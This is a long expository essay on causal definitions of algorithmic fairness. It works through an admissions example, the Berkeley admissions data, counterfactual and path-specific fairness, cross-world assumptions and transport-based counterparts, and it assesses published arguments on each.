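Nilforoshan and colleagues describe a college where race influences applicants' educational opportunities. Those opportunities influence how well prepared applicants are for college, which affects their test scores. But opportunity also affects scores directly, for example through access to test coaching. An admissions committee might think it legitimate for race to matter through preparation, which students need, but not through coaching.

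For the group 1 applicant, this means dividing up her 10 lost points. Suppose 6 are due to weaker preparation and 4 to a lack of coaching, and the college still requires a score of 75.

| What changes along with her group | Her score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 70 | Refuse |
| Coaching only | 74 | Refuse |
| Coaching and preparation | 80 | Admit |

The college's rule treats her unfairly only if the analyst counts the effect on preparation as unfair. The calculation in the middle row is also rather odd, because it uses group 0's schooling to calculate her coaching and group 1's schooling to calculate her preparation. No real change of group would produce that mixture, since it would have improved both her coaching and her preparation.

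These definitions are called path-specific because they follow the attribute's influence along some causal paths and block it on others. Nabi and Shpitser (2017) gave an early version in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, defining discrimination as an effect of the attribute on the outcome along certain paths. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) require that the person receive the same decision they would have received had the attribute been different along the unfair paths only. If every path counts as unfair, this is ordinary counterfactual fairness.

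Chiappa and Gillam also correct features that the protected attribute influences in both fair and unfair ways. Suppose a teacher's rating of an applicant rises by half a point for each point on the test, and group membership also affects the rating in a way the college accepts. If all 10 lost points are unfair, their method adds 10 points to the score and 5 to the rating, and leaves the accepted influence unchanged. They object that Nabi and Shpitser's method must average over the features on unfair paths, which discards the information those features contain about the individual.

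Someone still has to decide which causal paths from the attribute to the decision are acceptable. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) describes two starting points. A sceptic treats every path as suspect unless it passes through a "resolving variable", a feature that the attribute influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. Someone taking the benevolent view accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy, such as a name that reveals someone's race. The two views can disagree about any path that nobody has labelled, so it matters a good deal where the burden of proof lies and who does the labelling. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) presents institutions' ability to decide which paths are admissible as a feature of path-specific fairness, but an institution accused of discrimination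 has an interest in admitting most of them.

Nilforoshan and colleagues have a more basic objection to imposing any of these definitions on a decision-maker. They consider a college that wants more of its applicants to graduate and a diverse class, and prove that policies that satisfy the causal definitions are almost always worse on both counts than some policy that ignores them. Under one prominent definition, the college would have to give every applicant the same chance of admission.

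Ordinary counterfactual fairness can lead to that result when a person's record does not determine what her other record would have been. Each applicant's chance of admission must then equal an average of the chances attached to the records she might have had. For the record with the highest chance, the average can match only if all the alternative records have that same chance. The argument then applies to each of those records in turn, so every record connected to the first must have the same chance. This does not happen in the admissions case, because a 70 in group 1 corresponds to exactly 80 in group 0. The college can satisfy the definition by adding 10 points for group 1 and still prefer able applicants. The objection is therefore strongest against a college that imposes the definition on a noisy record, and much weaker against an auditor who uses the three steps to find out whom an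 existing rule has harmed.

### Sex and department choice at Berkeley

The 1973 Berkeley admissions figures are the standard example of a disputed path. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) gives the numbers for the six largest departments, which together admitted 45 percent of male applicants and 30 percent of female applicants. Department A admitted 62 percent of its 825 male applicants and 82 percent of its 108 female applicants. Department F was far more selective, admitting 6 percent of its 373 male applicants and 7 percent of its 341 female applicants.

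If these rates were people's actual chances, a woman who applied to department F would have a 7 percent chance of admission. If an analyst changed her sex but not her department, her chance would fall to 6 percent. If her choice of department changed too, she might have applied as a man to department A, where her chance would have been 62 percent.

Chiappa and Gillam regard the effect of sex through department choice as fair. Kusner and colleagues find it acceptable if the choice was under the applicant's control. In a later review, Loftus and colleagues call this a judgement call, which does not explain why men and women chose differently. If socialisation steered women's choices, as the original researchers thought, those choices were not entirely free. The effect would be even harder to excuse if women avoided some departments because of a reputation for treating women badly. The path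 that the analyst had declared fair would then include the university's own conduct.

Holding the department fixed also creates a statistical problem, which William Kruskal raised in an exchange with Peter Bickel, one of the original researchers. Suppose an unrecorded factor, such as an applicant's state of residence, influenced both where people applied and whether they got in. Men and women who applied to the same department might then differ in that factor, so their admission rates could be equal despite bias or unequal without it. Comparing different people with the same record has this weakness, and it applies here because analysts use the rates within each department to estimate what would have happened to one applicant.

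Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, reanalysed the figures with this in mind. In their model, ordinary counterfactual fairness implies equal overall admission rates for men and women, so the gap at Berkeley is evidence against it, whatever happened within departments. The right test for path-specific counterfactual fairness depends on whether there is a hidden common cause. If there isn't, an analyst can check whether sex and admission are related within each department. Departments should be checked separately because an average across them could be zero if one favoured men and another favoured women.

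If there may be a hidden common cause, only a weaker test is available. For each department, the analyst calculates what share of all male applicants applied there and got in, does the same for women, and keeps the larger figure. The analyst repeats this for applicants the department rejected, then adds the two larger figures. If sex has no direct effect on decisions, the sum cannot exceed 1. Bhadane and colleagues drew a million sets of probabilities consistent with the data for the six departments, and none gave a sum above 1. They concluded that the fairness of the Berkeley decisions is "undecidable" from these data.

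That conclusion is right, but the test had no real chance of finding bias at Berkeley. A department's sum can't exceed the share of men who applied there plus the share of women who did. Of the six departments, that total is largest for department C, which received about 12 percent of the men's applications and 32 percent of the women's, for a total of 44 percent. The figures would therefore have passed even if every department had admitted every man who applied and rejected every woman, because a hidden cause could explain that pattern. To learn more, an analyst would need data on some of the possible hidden causes, such as the applicants' qualifications, which the Berkeley table doesn't include.

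## How the two comparisons reach opposite verdicts

The college in the admissions case might use either of two rules to predict applicants' ability. Rule 1 uses the test score unchanged. Rule 2 adds 10 points to the score of anyone in group 1. Two applicants, one from each group, both scored 70.

| | Group 1 applicant and group 0 applicant, both with 70 | Group 1 applicant as she is and as she would have been in group 0 |
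|---|---|---|
| Rule 1: score alone | 70 and 70: passes | 70 and 80: fails |
| Rule 2: 10 extra points for group 1 | 80 and 70: fails | 80 and 80: passes |

Under Rule 2 the group 1 applicant gets 80 in both cases, because in group 1 she has a score of 70 and a bonus of 10, and in group 0 she would have had a score of 80 and no bonus. The verdicts are the same if we start from the group 0 applicant. He would have scored 60 in group 1, so Rule 1 would have given him 60 instead of 70, while Rule 2 would still have given him 70.

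If the college admits everyone with a prediction of at least 75, it rejects both applicants under Rule 1 and admits her but not him under Rule 2.

A compromise fails both comparisons. If the college adds 5 points for group 1, the applicant gets 75, which is 5 more than the group 0 applicant with the same score and 5 less than she would have got in group 0. With correct arithmetic, an auditor who compares equal records would report a bias in favour of group 1, and an auditor who changes the applicant's group would report a bias against it.

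### The general argument

The table illustrates an argument that Kusner and colleagues make with the equation X = A + U. Let A be −10 for group 1 and 0 for group 0. Rule 2 is then Ŷ = X − A = U, which is their example Ŷ = λU with λ = 1. Two people with the same score in groups a and a′ have values of Ŷ that differ by λ(a′ − a), which is the 10 points between 80 and 70 in the table. Changing one person's group leaves Ŷ the same. Kusner and colleagues admit that it may sound odd for race or gender to count as a cause of a counterfactually fair decision, but the 10-point gap is between two people with different abilities.

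The argument extends to any linear rule Ŷ = pX + qA. The gap between two people with equal scores is q(a − a′). If one person's group changes, their score changes too, so the gap is (p + q)(a − a′). The first gap is zero only if q = 0 and the second only if q = −p, so a linear rule passes both tests only if it ignores both the score and the group.

No rule that rewards higher scores can pass both tests. To pass the first, a rule must ignore the group once it has the score. To pass the second as well, it must treat a score of 70 like a score of 80, because the same person could have had either, and it must treat 80 like 90 for the same reason. If the college also never prefers a lower score to a higher one, it has to give everyone the same prediction, or the same chance, as in a lottery.

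The two comparisons still conflict when scores depend partly on luck, but the gap is smaller. If ability and luck vary equally, as before, the best estimate of ability from a score of 70 is 75 in group 1 and 70 in group 0. If the group 1 applicant had belonged to group 0 and had the same luck, she would have scored 80, and the best estimate from an 80 in group 0 is also 75. A college that predicts ability as well as it can therefore passes the within-person comparison but still treats applicants with equal records differently, by 5 points instead of the 10 without luck.

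### A rule that would reverse every decision

Averaging over people can hide unfairness even without holding a record fixed. Loftus and colleagues show this with an abstract rule, which can be restated in terms of admissions. Suppose half the applicants in each group were born in the first half of the year, and the college decides as follows.

| | In group 1 | In group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Born January to June | Admit | Refuse |
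| Born July to December | Refuse | Admit |

The college would admit half of the applicants if an intervention put everyone in group 1, and also half if it put everyone in group 0. Group membership therefore has no effect on average, yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision in the other group.

Loftus and colleagues direct this example at a criterion from Kilbertus and colleagues, which requires that

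P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)),

where R is the prediction and P is a proxy for the protected attribute, such as a name. Loftus and colleagues restate the criterion with the attribute itself in place of P. That is not quite what Kilbertus and colleagues proposed, since they chose proxies because interventions on race or gender are hard to conceptualise. But the objection survives the correction. If the college decides by birthday and by whether the name on the form is typical of group 1, changing the names reverses every decision and leaves the admission rate at one half.

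Kilbertus and colleagues also define an "individual" version, which compares predictions at the same recorded features. This version would expose the college if its files contained birthdays, because applicants born in March would have an admission rate of 100 percent under one kind of name and zero under the other. Without birthdays, the rates would be equal again. If the proxy affects the recorded features, this version compares different people, as Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge. They leave the question "What would have happened to me, if I had always belonged to another group" to counterfactual methods.

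No college decides by birthday, but a similar pattern could arise by accident. Suppose two admissions officers each read a random half of the files, and one favours men as strongly as the other favours women. The average effect of sex would be zero, yet many applicants of both sexes would have a valid complaint. An auditor could find the problem by checking each officer's decisions separately, if the college recorded who read which file.

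The example counts against the criterion more than against the predictors that Kilbertus and colleagues build to satisfy it. In their linear case, a feature X depends on the attribute, the proxy and noise:

X = αA + βP + N.

Suppose X is a reader's rating of an application, and a certain name changes it by β points. The prediction is a weighted sum of name and rating, R = λ₁P + λ₂X. Setting the name to p and substituting gives

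R = (λ₁ + λ₂β)p + λ₂(αA + N).

The name drops out if λ₁ = −λ₂β. This leaves R = λ₂(X − βP), in which the college subtracts the name's effect from the rating. If the equations hold for each applicant, the name drops out for each applicant and not just on average, so no reversal can occur. Loftus and colleagues make much the same point about their own version, which becomes counterfactual fairness again once an analyst takes the equations to describe how each person's features arise.

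The group-level wording has the advantage of requiring less. An experimenter could test it by randomising the names on application forms. Testing it without an experiment is harder, because comparing the average ratings of people with different names would mix the effect of the name with other effects of group membership. The correction removes only the effect that passes through the name. The term αA stays in the prediction, so a group 1 applicant would not recover any points she lost through bad schooling.

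### When the comparisons agree

The conflict in the two-rule table disappears if group membership affects nothing in the record. If both groups had gone to equally good schools, the group 1 applicant would have scored 80 in either group. Both comparisons would then test whether the college makes the same prediction for a group 1 applicant with an 80 as for a group 0 applicant with an 80. Loftus and colleagues point out that nobody needs an equation for the score in this case. A small effect produces a small conflict. If bad schooling lowered every group 1 score by one point, Rule 1 would fail the within-person comparison by one point.

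The comparisons also agree if the analyst treats every effect of group membership on the record as fair. In a path-specific analysis, the applicant then keeps her 70 in both groups, so Rule 1 passes and Rule 2 fails, as they do when she is compared with the group 0 applicant. The two auditors in the admissions case therefore disagree about whether the college may count the lost 10 points against her.

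Some rules fail both comparisons. If a college *deducted* 5 points from group 1, the group 1 applicant would receive 65, which is less than the group 0 applicant's 70 and less than the 80 she herself would have received in group 0.

### What each comparison protects

The across-individual comparison protects people from unequal treatment of equal records. Under Rule 2, the college refuses the group 0 applicant who scored 70 and admits someone with the same score whose file differs only in her group. He did not cause the bad schooling. Loftus and colleagues raise this objection to rules that equalise acceptance rates between groups. They argue that treating otherwise similar people differently because of a protected attribute can violate other intuitions about fairness and is sometimes illegal.

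There is also a practical argument for protecting equal records. A college that is allowed to adjust scores based on a causal model might get the model wrong, or choose one that favours the applicants it already wanted.

The strength of this case depends on what the 10 points represent. If bad schooling harms only test performance, her ability is 80 and his is 70, although their records look equal. Ability is what the college cares about, so Rule 2 is then the more accurate rule. Someone who believes in treating like cases alike should welcome the adjustment, as they would if the college converted marks from two examination boards to a common scale.

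Now suppose that bad schooling reduced her ability itself, so that she has an ability of 70 today and would have had 80 in group 0. Rule 2 then credits her with ability she would have had but doesn't. If places are limited, she could take one from a group 0 applicant who scored 78 and is now better prepared than she is. The two principles conflict here, and better measurement would not reconcile them.

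The same conflict arises for a bank that has to lend at rates that don't match borrowers' chances of repayment. Kusner and colleagues consider women whose businesses do worse because customers avoid them. They reply to the bank that fair lending could increase the number of successful businesses owned by women, which could in turn weaken the customers' prejudice, as affirmative action is meant to do. They believe that isolated acts of fairness help in the long run, and suggest modelling the effects, but give no estimate of them. But if the prejudice persisted, some of the women would be left with debts they couldn't repay.

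The within-person comparison protects people from disadvantages that the attribute produced. Loftus and colleagues defend it by arguing that it is unfair for people to do better or worse because of things outside their control. They connect this to luck egalitarianism, the view in political philosophy that justice requires correcting inequalities that come from luck rather than choice. They also cite studies in which most participants favoured redistribution, in ways that depended on how much control people had over their outcomes. The group 1 applicant did not choose her group or the schools that came with it. A college that takes her score at face value passes on the disadvantage, even if nobody there intends to.

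A comparison of equal records can't detect this harm, however large it is. Rule 1 would still pass if the schools became bad enough to lower group 1 members' scores by 30 points.

However, the argument from control probably applies more widely than its supporters want, because nobody chooses their natural ability either, and Rule 2 rewards ability without limit. So lack of control alone can't explain why a college should correct for group membership but not for talent. Supporters need a further premise, for example that the worse schooling was an injustice and that an unequal distribution of talent is not. That premise seems plausible, and it fits why societies protect some attributes and not others. But it makes the within-person comparison depend on a prior judgement about what is unfair, much as a similarity metric does.

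### Comparing people in a fictitious world

In *What is Fairness?*, Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2025, first circulated in 2022) try to combine the two ideas. They keep Aristotle's principle of treating equals equally, but they decide who is equal by imagining a world in which protected attributes have no causal effect on the outcome, either directly or through other features. Two loan applicants are equals if they would be equally likely to repay in that world.

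In the admissions case, the group 1 applicant scores 80 in the fictitious world. Her equals are therefore the group 0 applicants who scored 80, and Rule 2 treats her as it treats them. The college can also answer the group 0 applicant who scored 70 on his own terms. It treats like cases alike, but he and she are not alike once the effect of bad schooling is removed.

*Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions* (Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker, 2023) uses people's ranks to compute the fictitious records. If the applicant's score of 70 is higher than 80 percent of the scores in group 1, the analyst replaces it with the score that is higher than 80 percent of the scores in group 0. That score is 80 if ability is distributed the same way in both groups. If another factor such as region affects scores, the analyst ranks her among people from her own region. The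 analyst then converts any later features, as well as the outcome in the training data, and trains an ordinary model on the result.

No step in this procedure changes the applicant's group. Bothmann and his co-authors see this as an advantage, because philosophers have criticized the idea of intervening on race or gender. They call the method "quasi-individual" because nobody can identify the attribute's effect on a particular person, so the method has to use her rank instead.

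The analyst can build the fictitious world by raising group 1 to the level of group 0, lowering group 0 to the level of group 1, or choosing something in between. The 2023 paper treats these options as equally valid and finds that they differ mainly by a general shift in everyone's predictions. This shift doesn't change who gets in if the college has a fixed number of places, because the order of the applicants stays the same. The choice does matter with a fixed cutoff of 75, because the group 1 applicant gets in if the college raises her score to 80, but not if it leaves her at 70 and lowers everyone in group 0 by 10.

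Counterfactual fairness requires a rule to give a person the same prediction in the real and counterfactual worlds. The fictitious-world approach allows the real and fictitious predictions to differ. *Privilege Scores* (Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues, 2025) defines a person's privilege score as their predicted probability of a good outcome in the real world minus the prediction in the fictitious one. In an invented example, a bank rejects a woman for a mortgage because it estimates her chance of repaying at 0.30. In a world without gender effects, the estimate would have been 0.97, so her privilege score is −0.67.

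They then divide the score by its sources. About −0.25 comes from the effect of gender on her choice of degree and −0.12 from its effect on whether she has a leadership job. The bank might argue that a career path is a legitimate reason to expect a higher risk. The remaining −0.30 doesn't pass through either feature, and Bothmann and his co-authors think this could support a claim of unlawful discrimination. But this remainder comes from training the model on repayment data from the fictitious world, so the bank could reply that it may reflect what employers or customers did to women borrowers rather than anything the bank did.

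The same difficulty affects their results on real mortgages. Among 14,758 applications in Louisiana in 2022, white applicants had privilege scores about 0.22 higher than non-white applicants, other things being equal. The gap was 0.10 in Wisconsin and 0.04 in New York County. For non-white applicants in Louisiana, the largest contribution came from the part that no recorded feature explained. That could be direct discrimination, but the only financial features in the model were the size and purpose of the loan and whether the applicant's debts were below 36 percent of income. The model left out credit history, so the same result could come from a lender that considered information missing from the model.

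The pattern was clearer in the law school data, where Black students' predicted chance of passing the bar exam was on average 15 percentage points lower than in the fictitious world. Of those points, 11 came through the law school entrance exam. Bothmann and his co-authors conclude that policy should aim to equalise entrance exam scores. This follows only if whatever raises the scores also improves the preparation they measure, since higher scores alone won't help anyone pass the bar.

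Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, make the bolder claim that in the fictitious world, fairness no longer requires giving up accuracy. They used 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin, where lenders had approved 67.9 percent of white applicants and 48.6 percent of Black applicants. A model trained on the original data had a gap of 19 percentage points between the groups' predicted approvals. After conversion by rank, the gap was under 1 point. The model's chance of ranking a random approved applicant above a random refused one fell only from 71.6 to 71.3 percent.

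But the second figure measures how well the model predicts *converted* approvals, from which the method had already removed the racial gap. It is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would predict what happens to actual borrowers. Leininger and her co-authors would answer that the original approvals are a biased standard, which is reasonable if the whole racial gap is unjust. They assume it is, which is why they remove every effect of race on approval.

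They also mention a version of the fictitious world that keeps acceptable effects. A college that considered the effect of schooling on test scores acceptable could use this version. The group 1 applicant would then have a fictitious score of 70, which would make her equal to the group 0 applicant with a 70, and Rule 1 would be the fair one.

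## What data can and cannot say about one person

With enough files, a college can measure very precisely how well members of each group score. But no file contains one person's scores in both groups. To say what the group 1 applicant would have scored in group 0, an analyst therefore has to assume something about how people's scores in the two groups are related. Researchers call this a cross-world assumption because it links outcomes that no one can observe together, even in an experiment.

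The admissions case relies on such an assumption. In X = U − 10A, an applicant's ability U is the same in either group, so each applicant's scores under the two group memberships differ by exactly 10 points. Silva says that even experts can get confused about what an equation of this form means, and he gives an example that drops the assumption.

### The missing correlation

In Silva's example, everyone has a potential score in each group. Both scores follow bell curves, and the correlation between them is ρ. In the simplest version each score has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. (Silva's paper prints averages of 1, but its formula needs 0.) If someone scores x in one group, their score in the other group has

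average ρx and variance 1 − ρ².

Suppose the college's scores average 70 in group 0 and 60 in group 1, with a standard deviation of 10 in both. The group 1 applicant scored 70, which is one standard deviation above her group's average, so x = 1.

| ρ | Her other score in standard units | Her score in group 0 | Chance that it reaches 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | exactly 1 | exactly 80 | 100% |
| 0.5 | average 0.5, variance 0.75 | average 75, standard deviation 8.7 | 50% |
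| 0 | average 0, variance 1 | average 70, standard deviation 10 | 31% |

The correlation ρ could easily be below 1, because some students teach themselves well, which helps a lot in a school with poor teachers and much less in a good one. It is hard to believe that ρ is 0, since an applicant's score in one group would then be no help in predicting her score in the other. But nobody can find out whether ρ is 0.5 or 0.9. The two bell curves look the same in either case, and even an experimenter who could assign people to groups at random would get only one score from each person.

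Kusner and colleagues acknowledged this problem in their original paper. Infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, including experimental data, so the paper described the untestable part of a causal model as conjecture. According to Silva, the statistician Philip Dawid goes further and calls such assumptions metaphysical.

Silva's example includes a predictor that measures how many standard deviations a score is from the average of the person's own group. On the college's scale this is Rule 2, which adds 10 points for group 1. Rule 2 predicts 80 for the applicant. If she had belonged to group 0, it would have predicted whatever she scored there, which is certain to be 80 only if ρ = 1. So the rule is counterfactually fair only at ρ = 1.

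The average effect of group membership is 10 points for every ρ, so we cannot detect this from the average. At ρ = 0.5, about 16 percent of group 1 would have scored *lower* in group 0, and at ρ = 0, about 24 percent would have.

### Whether the criterion reduces to demographic parity

Rule 2 gives both groups the same distribution of predictions, a property called demographic parity. An auditor can check it from the files alone. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are basically equivalent. If they were right, fairness analysis could drop cross-world assumptions.

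A counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity if background factors have the same distribution in every group. Counterfactual fairness means that moving members of group 1 to group 0 would not change the distribution of their predictions for any given record, so it would not change the overall distribution either. Because background factors have the same distribution in both groups, the moved members would have the same distribution of predictions as the actual members of group 0. The two groups' predictions must therefore already have the same distribution, as demographic parity requires.

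Silva accepts this result for simple cases, and Kusner and colleagues had a related lemma in their supplement. The result fails if something influences both group membership and the background factors. For example, if northerners are more likely to belong to group 0 and also have more ability, a college that predicts ability perfectly is counterfactually fair but gives group 0 higher predictions on average. Rosenblatt and Witter defend their assumption on moral grounds, arguing that without it people's inherent "worthiness" would depend on their race or gender. That seems a poor reason, since where northerners live and how well they do on the test are matters of fact.

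The dispute is over the converse. Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and treat its output as an estimate of the person's background factor. A second predictor returns that factor. Changing the person's attribute doesn't change the factor, so the second predictor is counterfactually fair.

Silva objects that this confuses a mathematical construct with a cause. Suppose the college adopts a deliberately perverse rule that uses group 0's scores unchanged but predicts 130 minus the score for group 1, so that the best students in group 1 get the lowest predictions. Both groups' predictions still average 70 with a standard deviation of 10, so demographic parity holds and the construction permits the rule. The applicant who scored 70 gets a prediction of 60. Under the construction, her background factor is 60, so she would also have got 60 in group 0,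 whereas under the original equation she would have got 80.

Rosenblatt and Witter state that their claim depends on being able to build a causal model of their choice. They also cite a theorem by Nilforoshan and colleagues that parity need not imply counterfactual fairness once the causal model is specified. Their own theorem is correct within that limit, but it concerns what an analyst could stipulate, not what happened to any applicant, so Silva has the better argument. A useful one-way test remains. If nothing influences both the attribute and the background factors, an auditor can reject a rule that violates demographic parity without knowing ρ, although satisfying parity proves very little about a rule.

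Their experiments on the law school data show the same gap. They compared the three levels from Kusner and colleagues with two simple methods that adjust an ordinary model's predictions so that their distribution is about the same for every combination of race and sex. The simple methods had prediction errors of 0.919 and 0.921, compared with 0.936 for Level 2 and 0.908 for Level 3, which clearly failed demographic parity. Silva replies that such a failure means little if the causal model behind the method is wrong, and that "Level 1" in these experiments used every feature except race and sex, which is not what Kusner and colleagues proposed.

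Rosenblatt and Witter also compared how the methods ranked 40 Black men. The simple methods kept the ordinary model's order, while Levels 1, 2 and 3 changed it. Rosenblatt and Witter were surprised that Level 2 and the simple methods could meet the same fairness criteria yet rank individuals so differently. This can happen because demographic parity fixes only how many people in each group get each prediction, not which people. They propose that a fair method should preserve the order within each group, because someone who does better than another person under unfair conditions should also do better without them. This is a cross-world assumption, and several methods for computing counterparts depend on it.

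### One applicant or everyone with her record

The correlation is also relevant to whether the usual definition of counterfactual fairness concerns an individual, a point on which Silva and *Causal Fairness Analysis* disagree. Silva says he and his colleagues considered stricter wordings, including one that requires a person's two predictions to be equal with probability 1, and found them pointless.

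Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, had already described two other requirements, one weaker than the usual one and one stronger. The weaker, population fairness, requires only that setting everyone's attribute to the same value leave the overall distribution of predictions unchanged. The stronger, strong counterfactual fairness, which they describe as an individual-level notion, requires that changing the attribute leave each unit's prediction unchanged.

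If the college that decides by birthday and group leaves birthdays out of its files, it meets the usual requirement but not the strong one. Half of the group 1 applicants who scored 70 get in, and half would have got in had they belonged to group 0, but these are not the same people.

Silva is probably right to dismiss such cases for someone designing a predictor, since nobody would build this one, but an auditor of human decisions can't dismiss them so easily. If interviewers reward confidence in men and modesty in women but don't record their impressions, the files could show the same pattern. Silva says he and his colleagues had little interest in diagnosing existing outcomes when they devised the definition. When a decision depends on something unrecorded, the definition becomes an average over similar applicants.

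Silva also discusses an example from *Causal Fairness Analysis* in which gender lowers an employee's measured performance by one unit but directly raises their pay by one unit, so the two effects cancel. Plečko and Bareinboim find it unsatisfactory that this could count as fair when gender directly affects pay. But this is a different issue, because the effects cancel for every employee and the strong version would approve the pay too. As Silva points out, an analyst who wants to object to the direct effect needs a path-specific definition.

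### Building a counterpart from other people

Nobody can observe the score the applicant would have in group 0, so several methods construct her counterpart from data on people who are in that group.

Quantile matching uses ranks, as Bothmann and his co-authors do to compute records in their fictitious world. Plečko and Meinshausen describe a bank that wants to know what a woman's education and salary would have been if she had been a man. The method first converts her education by rank. It then finds her salary rank among women with her education and gives her the salary at that rank among men with the converted education. In the admissions case, the applicant's counterpart again has an 80.

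So far, the method has only compared different people, matching them by rank instead of recorded score. The 80 describes group 0. Treating it as the score the applicant would have had in that group requires assuming that she would have kept her rank. Plečko and Meinshausen call this the quantile preservation assumption and say that nobody can verify it. In Silva's example, it is equivalent to assuming ρ = 1. If the assumption is false, a classifier trained on the converted data still satisfies population fairness, but the method no longer guarantees that any individual would have received the same prediction in the other group.

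The assumption can also be less obvious. In *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study decisions that a program makes repeatedly about the same person. Their motivating case is a 12-week programme to reduce opioid painkiller misuse, in which software chose each week between a short automated call, a longer one and a call from a counsellor. They assume that one background factor determines each measurement, such as a pain score, and that raising the factor always raises the measurement, whatever the patient's race or sex. Patients with the same history would therefore keep the same ranking if their attribute changed. The method carries each patient's rank forward week by week, so a mistake about one week's pain score would also affect the next.

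#### Optimal transport

Ranks are harder to define when a record contains several features, since an applicant may be near the top on one and near the bottom on another. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues, 2021) uses optimal transport, a mathematical theory of how to turn one distribution into another while moving it as little as possible. If we picture each group as a pile of sand, a transport plan specifies where to move every grain of the first pile so that it takes the shape of the second, and a grain's new position is its counterpart.

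Suppose three applicants in group 1 scored 50, 60 and 70, and three in group 0 scored 60, 70 and 80. Here are three of the six ways to pair them:

| Pairing, from group 1 to group 0 | Total of squared distances |
|---|---|
| 50→60, 60→70, 70→80 | 300 |
| 50→60, 60→80, 70→70 | 500 |
| 50→80, 60→70, 70→60 | 1,100 |

Every pairing uses each group 0 score once, so all of them fit the files perfectly, but the applicant with a 70 has a counterpart with 80, 70 or 60, depending on the pairing. Optimal transport selects the pairing with the smallest total difference between scores. With a single feature and this measure of difference, that pairing always keeps everyone's rank.

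De Lara and colleagues apply the method to the heights and weights of 260 women and 247 men. They ask what height and weight Bob, who is 190 cm tall and weighs 80 kg, would have had as a woman, and get 177 cm and 59 kg. This is more realistic than changing Bob's recorded sex and leaving him at 190 cm. But the answer depends on treating the smallest total change as the right one, and no fact about human growth supports that. The choice of units can also matter. If an analyst recorded height in metres instead of centimetres, differences in height would add almost nothing to the total change, and Bob might get a different counterpart.

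They acknowledge that there is no quantitative rule for choosing a plan, but they argue for optimal transport partly because causal models have a similar problem. On the law school data, a linear causal model gave some students a grade average above the maximum of 4.0. Transport avoids this because it fits the other group's actual distribution, though it matched unusual students poorly. They also prove that the two approaches give the same counterparts under certain conditions, which many linear models meet.

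Fitting the other group's distribution helps only if that distribution is the right target. If group 0 contains more northerners, transport credits the group 1 applicant with some of the advantage of living in the north. Choosing a different plan doesn't fix this, because every plan has to reproduce the same wrong distribution.

#### Transport along a causal graph

*Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic, 2025) combines transport with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The method converts a person's features one at a time, starting with those nearest the protected attribute. For each feature, it finds the person's rank among members of their own group who have the same values for that feature's causes. It then takes the value at the same rank among members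 of the other group whose values for those causes match the person's converted ones. Each step is easy to explain, but the analyst has to know which way the arrows point.

In one example, a simulated person has two features and a predicted score of 18.24 percent. The person's counterpart gets 61.40 percent if the first feature influences the second, and 56.34 percent if the second influences the first. The data, the prediction formula and the person are the same in both calculations.

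The direction of an arrow can matter much less in practice. On the law school data, the same researchers predicted whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median, and computed how much higher Black students' predicted chances would have been if they had been white. For a model that used race, the average increase was 38.1 percentage points by quantile matching, 37.3 by ordinary optimal transport and 37.2 by their own method, transport along a graph. For a model without race, all three methods gave 18 or 19 points. This agreement is reassuring about the arithmetic, but it is not independent evidence that individual students would have kept their rank, because quantile matching and transport along a graph both assume this and optimal transport relies on a similar idea.

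### A disabled applicant to law school

In 2022, Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic described a case, which Silva quotes at length, where this assumption seems to fail badly. A law school applicant has a disability that halves the time she can study. She has still finished college, taken the entrance exam and done well enough to apply. She is presumably exceptional, and would have done extremely well without the disability. Yet her computed counterpart looks like an average applicant without the disability, so a counterfactually fair predictor would treat her as average.

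A law school's files contain only the people who applied, which limits what they can show about one applicant. Suppose the most able 10 percent of disabled people apply, along with the most able 50 percent of everyone else. An applicant in the middle of the disabled applicants is then at the 95th percentile of all disabled people. If she kept her rank among *applicants*, her non-disabled counterpart would be in the middle of the non-disabled applicants. If she kept her rank in the whole population, her counterpart would be at the 95th percentile of all non-disabled people, ahead of 90 percent of the non-disabled applicants. The school can make only the first calculation from its files.

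Silva replies that counterfactual fairness can recognise such an applicant. Suppose that the disability never raises anyone's score, and that the predictor rises with both the score a person would get with the disability and the score they would get without it. If a disabled woman and a non-disabled man both scored 70, she would have scored at least 70 without the disability, and he would have scored at most 70 with it. Her score in each case is therefore at least as high as his, and so is her prediction.

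This argument is valid and shows that the definition doesn't force anyone to ignore what she has overcome. But it guarantees only that she does no worse than somebody with the same score. If disabled applicants typically score 60 and the others 70, a calculation that raises her from 60 to 70 satisfies Silva's condition. Fawkes and his co-authors object to that same calculation, because they think she would have scored well above 70. To estimate how far above 70, an analyst needs evidence about people who didn't apply and an assumption about her rank among them.

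### Bounds

An analyst who doesn't want to guess ρ can report every answer that fits the data. Suppose the college uses Rule 1, the score alone, with a cutoff of 75. With the averages used above, 6.7 percent of group 1 and 30.9 percent of group 0 reach the cutoff. If nothing influences both group and score, then 30.9 percent of group 1 would have reached it as members of group 0. At most 6.7 percent of group 1 could reach it both as members of group 1 and as members of group 0. So between 24.2 and 30.9 percent of group 1 applicants were refused but would have been admitted as members of group 0. That range is narrow, but the college can't work out which applicants they are.

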